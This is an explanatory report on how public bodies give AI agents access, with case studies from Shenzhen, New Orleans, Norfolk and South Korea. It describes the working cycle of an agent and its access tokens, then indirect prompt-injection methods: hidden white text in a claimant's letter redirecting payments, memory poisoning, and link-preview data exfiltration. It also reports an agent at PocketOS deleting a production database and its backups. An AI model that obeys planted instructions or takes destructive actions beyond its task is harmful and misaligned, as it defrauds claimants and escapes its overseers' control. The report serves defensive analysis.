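# AI agents in public bodies: access, security and accountability

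## What a public body hands over when it gives an AI agent access

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal in several steps and act on other systems. Public bodies (ministries, city governments, benefits offices, publicly owned utilities) have begun to use agents to work through case files, speak with citizens by phone and, in some places, control machinery. Many started with simpler uses of the same technology. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Employees typically used it for summaries, emails, code and calendars.

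When a program only drafts letters, an official decides whether to send them. An agent can send them itself, but only if the public body gives it accounts to act from, permissions in databases and, in effect, a share of the body's legal powers. Together these make up the agent's institutional access. The amount of access largely determines how much damage an outsider could do through the agent, and to some extent affects who can answer for that damage afterwards.

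### The working cycle of an agent

In joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a language model with external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email, a payment, a phone line or a command to a machine.

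An agent starts work when someone sets a goal, or when an event such as an incoming letter triggers a standing one. Software around the model combines the goal, a description of each available tool and any material the task involves into a text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit that its designers set. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software holds the access credentials and carries out actions such as altering a record or making a bank transfer.

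A hypothetical benefits office with 400,000 claimants has given its agent the standing goal of handling changes that claimants report. One claimant writes that her rent has gone up and encloses the new lease, and the agent goes through the cycle four times.

| Step | Account | Access token | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter | The agent's account in the mail system | A key to the folder for incoming post | Read documents |
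| Open the claimant's file | The agent's account in the case system | A key to case records, valid for one hour | Read and add to files |
| Change the payment | The agent's account in the payments system | A separate key to payments | Change an amount |
| Tell the claimant | The agent's account in the mail system | A key to outgoing post | Send letters in the office's name |

An access token is a digital key that lets a program act on an account without a password. Anyone who presents the token gets the access it grants, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against tokens that never change or that several agents share. The last column of the table omits most of the decisions that matter. "Read files" can mean this claimant's file or all 400,000. "Change an amount" may or may not include changing the bank account that receives it. The office might also have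 skipped the separate accounts and let the agent work under a caseworker's login. The records would then show the caseworker raising the rent allowance.

### Why text from outside can work as an instruction

Suppose the letter, which arrived as an electronic document, also contains a sentence in white type on a white background, with an instruction to make a larger payment into a different bank account. A caseworker would never see the sentence, but the agent's software copies it, with the rest of the letter, into the same text that holds the office's own instructions.

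Prompt injection is text that an AI system takes as an instruction although its author has no right to instruct it. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no direct access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview. The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database code, usually written in SQL, into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers eventually solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command.

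No such repair exists for a language model. A database processes commands and data differently, but a language model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it computes a likely next token. The office's instruction and the claimant's letter are both part of that sequence. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

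Developers try to restore the missing distinction with labels. They mark one stretch of text as the user's words and another as a tool's output, and train the model to take orders only from the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state, whose words the model was treating a passage as. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then labelled every line of a conversation about gardening as the user's. The classifiers still gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning, and only 2% of being the user's words. Because style can outweigh labels in this way, a model can treat a sentence in a claimant's letter as an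 order from the office if it sounds like one.

A model can therefore resist a planted instruction because it recognises the text as outside material, in which case the wording makes no difference. But it may resist only because the sentence resembles attacks from its training, and then a new wording can get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences depend mostly on resemblance. Such defences may still work often, and measured rates of successful attack differ a great deal between models and between tests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats labels and warnings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. Specialists from five security companies told the French technology site Clubic, for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, that no current model is immune. Their companies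 sell protection, but their view is consistent with the research.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

An outsider hijacks an agent by manipulating it into using its permissions on their behalf. Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a trusted program that is led into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The letter-writer cannot change payments directly, but can get the agent to do it. The payments system receives a valid token from a valid account, and nothing in the request shows that it began as white type in a letter.

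The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes control of a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, because the log shows a trusted agent acting within its permissions. In another of their scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group simply asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it has write access to the whole file system.

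In ordinary software, a programmer can repair a confused deputy, typically by making it check who it is acting for. With a language model that check is unreliable, for the reasons above, and David C calls such models "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to consider what could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call. If the organisation could not accept the result, the task may be a poor one for a language model.

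Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The benefits agent would get a token that opens only the file of the claimant whose letter has come in, and a payments permission that covers the rent element but not the bank account. The white sentence in the letter might still lead the agent to raise one person's allowance, but the agent could not reach the other claimants' files. In the imaginary office, the reach of the compromise, meaning everything an attacker can read, change or set in motion through one compromised agent, shrinks from 400,000 files to one without any improvement in the model.

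Under a stricter version of the principle, which David C takes from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a claimant's letter could then do only what she can do, such as report a change and perhaps look at her own file, but it could not set the payment. This rule is attractively simple, but it prevents most of what the office wanted the agent to do. Dividing the work between two agents can restore some of it. The first agent, which has almost no permissions, reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for the date, new rent and address. The second agent acts on the form and never sees the letter. A false rent can still reach the second agent, but an order to redirect the money cannot, because the form has no field for it.

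The other way is human approval, which requires a person to authorise an action before the agent carries it out. Officials disagree about this, partly because of the staff time it takes. If the imaginary office receives 2,000 letters a day and each needs a three-minute approval, approvals alone take 100 hours a day, the work of about thirteen full-time officials. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that at a Washington event in October 2026, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with shrinking staffs could keep a person at every step, and preferred to rely on tight permissions and continuous monitoring. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," Rojas said. An office can compromise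 by reserving approval for actions it cannot undo, but it has to know beforehand which those are.

Tight permissions also help when there is no attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

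### What sets public bodies apart

PocketOS is a private company, and the mechanism described so far would work the same way in a public body. The consequences would differ, because a public body has legal powers over people. Its officials grant licences and subsidies, impose fines and, in the most serious cases, put people in jail. A shop's customer can claim a refund if an agent misreads a letter and gets the order wrong. If the benefits office's agent misreads a letter, the claimant receives an official decision against her, which will usually stand until she gets someone to overturn it.

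The benefits office also holds information that a claimant had no real choice about supplying. It knows her income, her household and perhaps her state of health, because she cannot get benefits without disclosing them. A customer who distrusts a company's new software can withhold her data or go to a competitor, but a claimant has no other benefits office to go to. The office therefore does not face the pressure that dissatisfied customers put on a careless firm, and complaints, courts and elected representatives have to supply that pressure instead. For the same reason, the agent's access to data matters more. In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the signs of a poor system include having no clear purpose and connecting to databases that its task does not need.

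Public bodies also have duties to give reasons and keep records. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that administrative law in most democracies obliges public bodies to justify consequential decisions to the people affected. They sort the systems that governments call AI into five classes, and separate two classes only where the technical difference changes something of public importance, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

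In hand-coded systems, such as the software that decides eligibility for benefits in several US states, people write the rules. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still read them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. With black-box systems, even experts cannot usefully inspect what the system has learned. General-purpose systems, such as language models, are black boxes, usually trained by an outside company for no particular task. New York City's chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, was one. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that also act. For example, Estonia's government is rebuilding Bürokratt, originally a hand-coded chatbot, so that it can fetch information from across the public sector.

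An agent therefore brings the existing problems of opacity and dependence on a supplier, and adds its own. When a system produces single outputs, an office can check each one before or after use. An agent takes a series of actions, so the office has to monitor it while it runs and be able to interrupt it. Few offices are set up for this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, drew on the literature and interviews with civil servants, and found that public-sector oversight relied on separate compliance units and occasional approvals. Such approvals give little assurance about what an agent will do months later with a new tool.

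Agents create a different problem for the duty to give reasons. An agent asked why it reduced a payment will produce a fluent explanation, but according to the typology, nothing guarantees that such an explanation reflects what led to the action. The claimant might receive a readable letter of reasons that has little to do with why her payment changed, and so contest the wrong thing.

Public administration's procedures are repetitive and unusually well documented, which should make agents easier to use and supervise, but it is hard to tell from present evidence whether it does. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on standard tests for agents, looking for tests that used realistic public-sector tasks, followed whole processes and reported cost and fairness as well as success. No test met all their criteria.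 An office that buys an agent because of its test scores is therefore relying on tests designed for another purpose.

### Accountability, and the gap

If the agent has wrongly cut a payment, somebody should answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) proposes a narrow sense of "accountability", a word people use for almost anything good about government. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the benefits case, the actor would be the office or someone in it, and the forum might be a court, an ombudsman, the national auditors or a parliamentary committee.

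Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from providing information voluntarily. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, since an office can publish everything without anyone in particular examining it. The same is true of an agent's logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of 63 publicly visible artifacts from the infrastructure around agents, found traces of past actions much easier to inspect than the arrangements for checking an action independently, recovering from it or contesting it. Developers may have unpublished controls, so the audit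 cannot show that such arrangements are missing. Its conceptual point still holds that a system is "only well documented" if it logs everything but offers no independent judgement and no route to a remedy.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that an AI agent cannot itself be the accountable actor. Being accountable is a status, a little like being a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear the consequences. Nobody can fine an agent or make it regret anything. A forum therefore has to look to the people around the agent, where it faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Several people each did a little: a manager approved the project, an engineer set the permissions, a supplier built the agent on another company's model, and a caseworker was nominally in charge of the file. Bovens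 lists four ways for a forum to proceed: it can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but agents make it the hardest because someone has to reconstruct who contributed what.

Writers on AI call the result an accountability gap. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a 2019 guide, used the term for cases in which people subject to an automated decision cannot hold the responsible parties to account. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished a gap in public accountability from gaps in culpability, moral accountability and what they call active responsibility. In Bovens's terms, an accountability gap is a harmful public act that no forum can make anyone explain, correct and bear consequences for. This report adds correction to his list because a claimant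 who is behind on her rent needs the money, and a minister's resignation would not provide it.

Nguyen and colleagues hold that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions cannot produce accountability, whatever effort is made, until the arrangement itself changes. That seems right for an anonymous operator who releases an agent on the internet, but it fits a public body less well because there is normally someone to hold responsible. A benefits office has an address, a budget and a minister, and courts can usually proceed against it without first settling which employee was at fault. The ICO likewise treats organisations as responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy. A public body is more likely to have trouble explaining what went wrong. An office can admit the error and repay the claimant, yet still be unable to reconstruct why the agent cut her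 payment. In that case, it also cannot say how many of the other 399,999 claimants have the same error in their files.

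## AI agents handling case files in Shenzhen, and Beijing's warnings about the same software

Futian is the central district of Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China. In March 2026 its government began using AI agents to check the documents in permit applications and work through complaints from the public, tasks much like those in the imaginary benefits office. The agents run on a local adaptation of OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a computer for its user. Within a week of the launch, central government bodies issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, including instructions to public employees not to install it at work.

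### From "AI employees" to agents

According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing for legislators about to visit Shenzhen, Futian district released its own government language model in July 2023. In February 2025 it connected that model to DeepSeek, an openly available Chinese language model, and introduced 70 "AI employees". These were user accounts that staff could use for 240 kinds of task, such as correcting the format of official documents or turning interview records into draft enforcement papers. According to district figures in Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025), the format corrections were more than 95% accurate, but that is little evidence that the content was right.

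The 2025 version mainly answered questions and drafted text. Version 2.0, which the district released on 6 March 2026, can split a job into steps, schedule them, correct its own errors and store what it has learned for later jobs (Wei, 2026, *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*).

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw and published it in November 2025. It can organise email or book flights, and it works with models from several companies (Baptista, 2026, *Shenzhen district backs OpenClaw boom despite growing security concerns*). Chinese users call it "the lobster" because its logo is a red lobster, and Futian's agents became the "Government Lobster".

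It is less clear how much of OpenClaw the district uses. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes the core of the new version, DinTal Claw, as a localised OpenClaw, but Wei writes that the contractor developed its core architecture independently. (The two newspapers also give the contractor different English names, Aquaintelling and Kuakua Jingling, apparently for the same firm.) This difference affects how far the warnings that followed apply to DinTal Claw. If the contractor wrote its own code, that code may not have the programming flaws that researchers have found in OpenClaw. A hidden instruction in a document could still affect either program, because that weakness lies in the language model.

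### The permit check and the complaints

The first task is checking applications to change hygiene permits for public premises. A business submits seven documents online, including identity papers and the existing permit. The agent downloads them, checks them and writes a review report with a recommended conclusion, which an official then reads. The agent takes minutes to do a pre-check that could take a full working day by hand.

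The official also makes the decision, at least formally. Under rules that Futian issued in September 2024, an AI employee is only an auxiliary tool, and its output takes effect only when a "human guardian", a named member of staff, confirms it. District officials have said that the guardian is responsible for any problem. This arrangement assigns responsibility more clearly than many public bodies have, but it could leave a junior official answering for permissions that somebody else set.

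The rule that forbids the agent to decide will not stop a hijacked agent, but an account without permission to make decisions would. Wei and China Daily both describe the documents that go into the permit check, but neither describes the agent's permissions, such as whether it can open other applicants' files or write to the permit register. In China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026), the contractor emphasises that the system has only nine core tools and presents this as a security feature. Fewer tools are easier to audit, but a single tool that can run any command on a computer would give an attacker more power than fifty narrow ones.

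The second task is analysing complaints. In Wei's example, cosmetic medicine, staff used to spend between two weeks and a month sorting thousands of complaints by hand, labelling and counting them, tracing the causes and writing a report. Now a researcher at the district's complaints centre gives a single command, and the agent goes through the stored complaints, identifies the main grievances and their causes, compares how other large cities handle them, and drafts recommendations.

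The official's check is weaker here because a guardian who doubts a report on several thousand complaints would have to redo much of the work, whereas a permit report can be checked by opening seven documents. Mistakes are also less likely to surface. A business that wrongly fails the permit check will probably protest, but nobody outside the office would notice if the agent put 300 complaints in the wrong category and inspectors visited the wrong clinics as a result.

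### The warnings of March 2026

On Tuesday 10 March, four days after Futian's launch, the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". According to China Daily (2026), CNCERT was concerned that OpenClaw needs access to local files, the ability to call outside services and permission to install extensions in order to work, so an attacker who finds a way in can easily take control of the whole system. CNCERT also warned that an indirect prompt injection in a web page could make OpenClaw give away the system's keys. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) also lists accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins as risks.

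The next day, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's National Vulnerability Database published "six dos and six don'ts", as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) noted. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), is addressed to party and government bodies as well as companies and individuals. The database warned offices that connect the program to their existing systems that a compromise could spread through the internal network and expose other systems and databases. It recommended a separate network segment, minimal permissions, complete logs, and a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings.

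The restrictions on staff are less certain because the authorities did not publish them. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites anonymous sources who said that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Several organisations told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, while other notices only required prior approval. *China warns state staff over OpenClaw AI agent security risks*, Invezz's summary of Reuters' reporting, adds a source whose organisation had advised against the program without banning it. The evidence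 supports a mix of bans, approval requirements and advice, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* goes too far.

An official could obey these notices fully and still work with Futian's agents. The notices were mostly aimed at employees who installed a fashionable program on their own initiative, while Futian commissioned a system and assigned people to supervise it. But the technical risks come with the program's permissions, whoever installs it.

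### Why a district would go ahead, and why Beijing held back

The practical case for Futian's agents is fairly strong. Li Xiaoming, a data management official in the district, told China Daily that the aim was to free front-line staff from long, tedious tasks. The permit check is very well suited to an agent because the documents are known in advance, the work is repetitive, and an official sees the result. District staff also handle these forms every day, so they can spot a useless tool sooner than a ministry could.

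The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the national planning commission, also encourage government departments to explore agents. On 7 March, Longgang, another Shenzhen district, published draft measures offering up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in subsidies and financing to companies that build notable OpenClaw applications. A week later it hosted an event where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed the program for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* reported that at least seven local governments announced funding within days. Other local governments use the software in their own offices. According to Zhang's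 *Local governments in China adopt OpenClaw-based AI 'agent' for administrative work* (2026), an agent in Yixing processes documents and analyses public feedback, and one in Shaoxing helps with compliance checks.

An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia, whose article KrASIA republished, that many such moves simply follow the trend, and that officials can look backward if they do not keep bringing up AI. Her government had pushed DeepSeek just as hard a year earlier and now mostly used a different model. This competition rewards districts much more for announcing an agent than for finding out what it can access.

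Part of the case for central caution is that government systems share networks and data, so a compromise in one district can reach offices that had no say in the decision to deploy. To limit this risk, the 2025 guidelines direct county-level governments, a tier that includes city districts, to use the models and computing resources of the government above them and, in principle, not to build their own. Futian arguably complies in part, because its DeepSeek upgrade followed the city's offer of DeepSeek services to all districts. But the guidelines centralise models and computing power, while an agent's accounts, tools and memory belong to the software around the model, so a district can use an approved model and still give the agent far too much access.

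Beijing and Futian disagreed less than the week's headlines suggested. Beijing also wanted AI agents in government, provided that controls were in place first. The evidence that Futian had those controls is largely one assurance.

### What the external network protects

Xiao Yanghua, the contractor's chief scientist, told China Daily that the agents are "securely integrated within the government's external network" and use its existing cloud security. He is a professor at Fudan University and knows the system well, but his company is also selling it to other governments. No district official gives the same assurance in the reports of the launch.

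Futian's "external" network is a government network separate from its internal one, not the public internet. It consists of an office network and a public-service network, according to the Futian government services and data bureau's accounts for 2023. Placing the agents there helps protect them against a common attack. Many OpenClaw installations are directly exposed to the internet (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026), and attackers can search for them. A state research centre for industrial security counted more than 80 known flaws that an attacker could try on an exposed installation, according to Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026). If Futian's network keeps strangers from connecting to the agents, those flaws become much harder to exploit.

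A permit applicant can get a hidden instruction to the agent without connecting to it. The applicant uploads seven documents through the official website, and the agent fetches them. Cloud security that checks accounts and network traffic is unlikely to stop a document containing such an instruction, because it arrives the same way as every honest application. The ministry database's six don'ts include reading untrusted documents. That is sensible advice for someone running the software on a laptop, but a permit office cannot follow it because it has to read documents from strangers to process their applications.

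The harm a hidden instruction could do depends on the agent's permissions, which the published accounts leave out. At the least, it might change a recommendation from refuse to approve. The guardian could catch that, but only by opening the documents as well as the report, which would use up some of the time saved. If the agent's account covers other applications, the instruction could make it read those too. An instruction stored in the agent's long-term memory as "experience" might also influence later applications from other people. The ministry database listed this risk, known as memory poisoning, for agents in financial trading, but the mechanism is not specific to trading.

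Data could also leave before the guardian sees anything. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent writes a web link containing a user's secrets. Some messaging apps automatically load a preview of any link, which sends the secrets to the attacker even if nobody clicks. The external network could help a great deal if it blocks the agents from contacting unknown addresses, but Xiao's assurance does not cover whether it does.

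During a consultation on draft rules for "robot employees", a resident raised the danger of agents going wrong. Futian's human resources bureau replied that the rules confine the robots to preset tasks, and provide for monitoring of abnormal behaviour and an emergency stop. These measures suit an agent that starts deleting files, but not one that recommends approval for the wrong hotel, because that looks like normal work.

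A better defence would be the two-agent arrangement described earlier, in which information passes between the agents on a fixed form. This would work well for seven standard documents but badly for the complaints, which are valuable for what people write in their own words.

### Since the spring

Both the deployment and the warnings continued after March. CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued further OpenClaw guidelines on 22 March, this time with separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. In July the ministry's vulnerability database published a warning about another agent, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. According to ChinaTechNews's *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database alleged that some versions could send users' locations and identifiers to the company without consent.

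On 8 May the central government published its first general policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The government wants clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. The user keeps the final say in every case. In a permit office the user is the official, so this protects the official's authority and does nothing directly for the applicant. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and recalls. The policy also lists "assisted administrative approval" among the uses to explore, which closely matches Futian's permit check.

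Meanwhile, Futian had expanded to 43 kinds of AI employee by June, according to Song, Lin and Dang (2026) in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线*. They report that the complaint analysis, which Wei had described in March as almost instant, takes a day instead of about two weeks, with a guardian reviewing the result. This is still a large saving, and it is more believable than Wei's claim. Residents' satisfaction with the handling of their complaints and reports rose from 48% to about 70%, but the district had introduced AI throughout the process, from assigning cases to follow-up calls, so the increase does not measure the agents' own contribution.

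None of these accounts mentions a security incident. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because the district and its contractor supplied most of the information, and a successful injection might look like an ordinary recommendation. Futian's human resources bureau also said that departments must evaluate their robots regularly and use the results to decide whether to keep them. The published figures mostly measure speed. It would be more informative to know how often guardians overrule the agent's recommendation on a permit. A rate near zero could mean that the agent is very good or that the guardians have stopped opening the documents. The district could find out which by adding a few deliberately faulty applications to the queue.

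## AI agents that answer and place calls for cities and emergency services

Outsiders can reach Futian's agents only by submitting a document or a complaint. Some cities have put agents on the telephone, where anyone who can speak can reach them. Typically, software turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. A spoken sentence can therefore act as an instruction to the model, as a hidden line in a document can. The agents in New Orleans, in Norfolk, Virginia, and in South Korea's welfare offices can do very little besides talk, and this limit protects the public more than the quality of their models does.

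### New Orleans: one question for callers near a crash

The Orleans Parish Communication District runs New Orleans' 911 emergency line and its 311 line for city services. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that a car accident usually brings 20 or more calls to 911. All calls used to join one queue, so someone reporting a heart attack could wait behind a dozen people reporting the same accident. In autumn 2023, the district began using an agent from Carbyne, a maker of emergency call software, to handle the duplicate calls.

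The district describes the procedure in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The agent takes a call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the answer is "yes", the agent says the district knows about the accident, asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells the rest they may hang up. The district logs and records the call as usual.

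Some of the coverage left out the condition that every operator must be busy before the agent takes a call. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, reprinted from the local newspaper, says callers near a crash go to the agent "immediately". The district states both conditions, as does Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), which followed a misleading headline in a Shreveport newspaper. The agent is much easier to defend if every operator is busy, because the caller would otherwise wait in a queue.

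The agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single accident, according to district figures in International Business Times UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. The agent answers only when all call-takers are busy, so either crash calls tend to arrive in bursts that occupy everyone, or the figure covers only those bursts. Fasold estimates that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing and that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day.

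Staff checked the agent by listening to every call it handled in the first three months. Fasold said they found no call that the agent had wrongly taken or wrongly left alone. A spokesman said that 100% were "processed properly" but did not specify what that meant. Recordings are a good test of whether the agent followed its script, but a weaker test of whether the script suited the caller. If a woman says "yes" and hangs up without mentioning that she also saw a second car leave the road, the recording will reveal no error. To find such cases, the district would have to compare the calls with what responders found at the scene.

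The agent also answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd, and then passed them to a person. According to Fasold, the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds. The agent's answering of these calls appears to conflict with the published conditions, under which the first calls about a new event should go to a person unless a crash nearby is already on record. The case shows that the agent can end up answering calls about something much worse than a traffic accident, though the delay was short and a human operator might have made the same guess about a truck hitting pedestrians.

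Critics worry most about callers who cannot say what they mean. El Comercio's *Nueva Orleans es la primera gran ciudad de EE. UU. que usa* quotes an online commenter who claims to have been a 911 operator for eleven years and describes a victim of domestic violence pretending to order a pizza. The script works in that case because a pizza order is not a "yes". It works less well for a frightened or confused person who says "yes" and then takes "you may hang up" as an order. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, objects that a single missed case could lead to a death. Callers can also die waiting in a long queue, so the useful comparison is how long callers with other emergencies waited before and after 2023. The district's public argument is mainly about staff time.

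### Norfolk: answers from approved documents

Norfolk put its agent on the non-emergency line, where it handles more than 40% of calls, according to WTKR, a local television station. The same staff answer emergency and non-emergency calls, and they work 12.5-hour shifts. They can go from a call about a cardiac arrest to one about a missed rubbish collection, then to a house fire. Steven Summerlin, who manages the centre, hopes that fewer routine calls will leave staff sharper for emergencies. He gave no data showing that response times have improved.

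The agent, which Amazon supplies, holds an ordinary conversation instead of offering a menu. It answers from a fixed set of documents that staff compiled from the city's web pages and their own knowledge of procedures. It can transfer the call to another department or to a person, and callers can ask for a person at any time. The agent speaks only English for now, because officials did not want someone to have a long conversation in another language and then reach an employee who needed an interpreter to continue it.

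Amazon sends the city daily reports on how many calls the agent resolved without a transfer. The 40% may include some failures, because a caller who gives up also ends the call without a transfer. Officials can look for these failures in the transcripts and recordings, and they add material to the documents when the agent could not answer a question. Because people make these changes, a caller cannot change the answers others receive by repeating a false claim.

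Norfolk uses AI on 911 calls only to transcribe them and alert supervisors to words such as "gunshot" or "not breathing". A dispatcher is also listening, so a person will probably hear any word the software misses.

### South Korea: calls that the public body places

In South Korea, public bodies use an AI service called CareCall to phone residents. Naver, the country's largest internet company, built the first version in 2020 to ask people in quarantine about Covid symptoms. In November 2021 it moved the service to a language model and offered it to municipalities for calling people who live alone. The country had recently introduced a law on preventing "lonely deaths". *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025, 140 institutions used the service to call about 30,000 people. It has since expanded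 to the Japanese city of Izumo, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

An employee registers the recipient on a website, and the agent calls once or twice a week for a minute or more of open conversation about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out. If nobody answers, it tries up to three more times and then reports a missed call. After each conversation, a separate program rates the five topics and flags signs of an emergency, such as chest pain. Staff see the results on a dashboard and can listen to the recording. They call the person themselves if something seems wrong.

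*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the service in use. The researchers observed or interviewed 34 users, monitoring staff and developers. Many users were lonely and liked the calls. Some preferred the agent to officials and friends because they did not feel they were burdening it. But the developers struggled to control what it said. It invited people to go hiking with it, although its example conversations contained nothing like that, and it told one person to stay healthy so as not to burden the family.

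The early version also forgot everything between calls, so it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had gone for a walk. Naver added a memory in 2022. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,252 calls with and without it, and found that people disclosed more about their health when the agent remembered them. These disclosures help a welfare office notice problems, but they also give it more private information to hold, which made some users uneasy.

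Evidence that the calls improve health is weaker. Kang and colleagues followed 80 people with dementia for 31 weeks, and the group's median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6 on a 15-point scale. The study had no control group, and Naver's cloud company was one of the institutions behind it. Naver's *CareCall Social Value Measurement* (2026), by researchers at Yonsei University, compared districts with and without the service and credited the service with a 9.2% fall in emergency room visits among people over 60. The service reaches only a small fraction of that age group, so it is very unlikely to have caused a fall of that size across whole districts. The study also valued the service at 14.4 billion won for the institutions surveyed. About three quarters of that sum comes from counting every detected risk of suicide or solitary death as a death prevented.

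The same survey found only small savings in staff time. Less telephoning by staff accounted for about a thousandth of the total value, and some of the efficiency measures were negative. Naver's Japanese subsidiary nevertheless claims, in the Cabinet Secretariat entry *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス*, that five people can now handle calls to 10,000 residents, which used to take a hundred people. Both could be true if staff no longer make the calls themselves but have new work following up on what residents say.

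### What a lying caller could achieve

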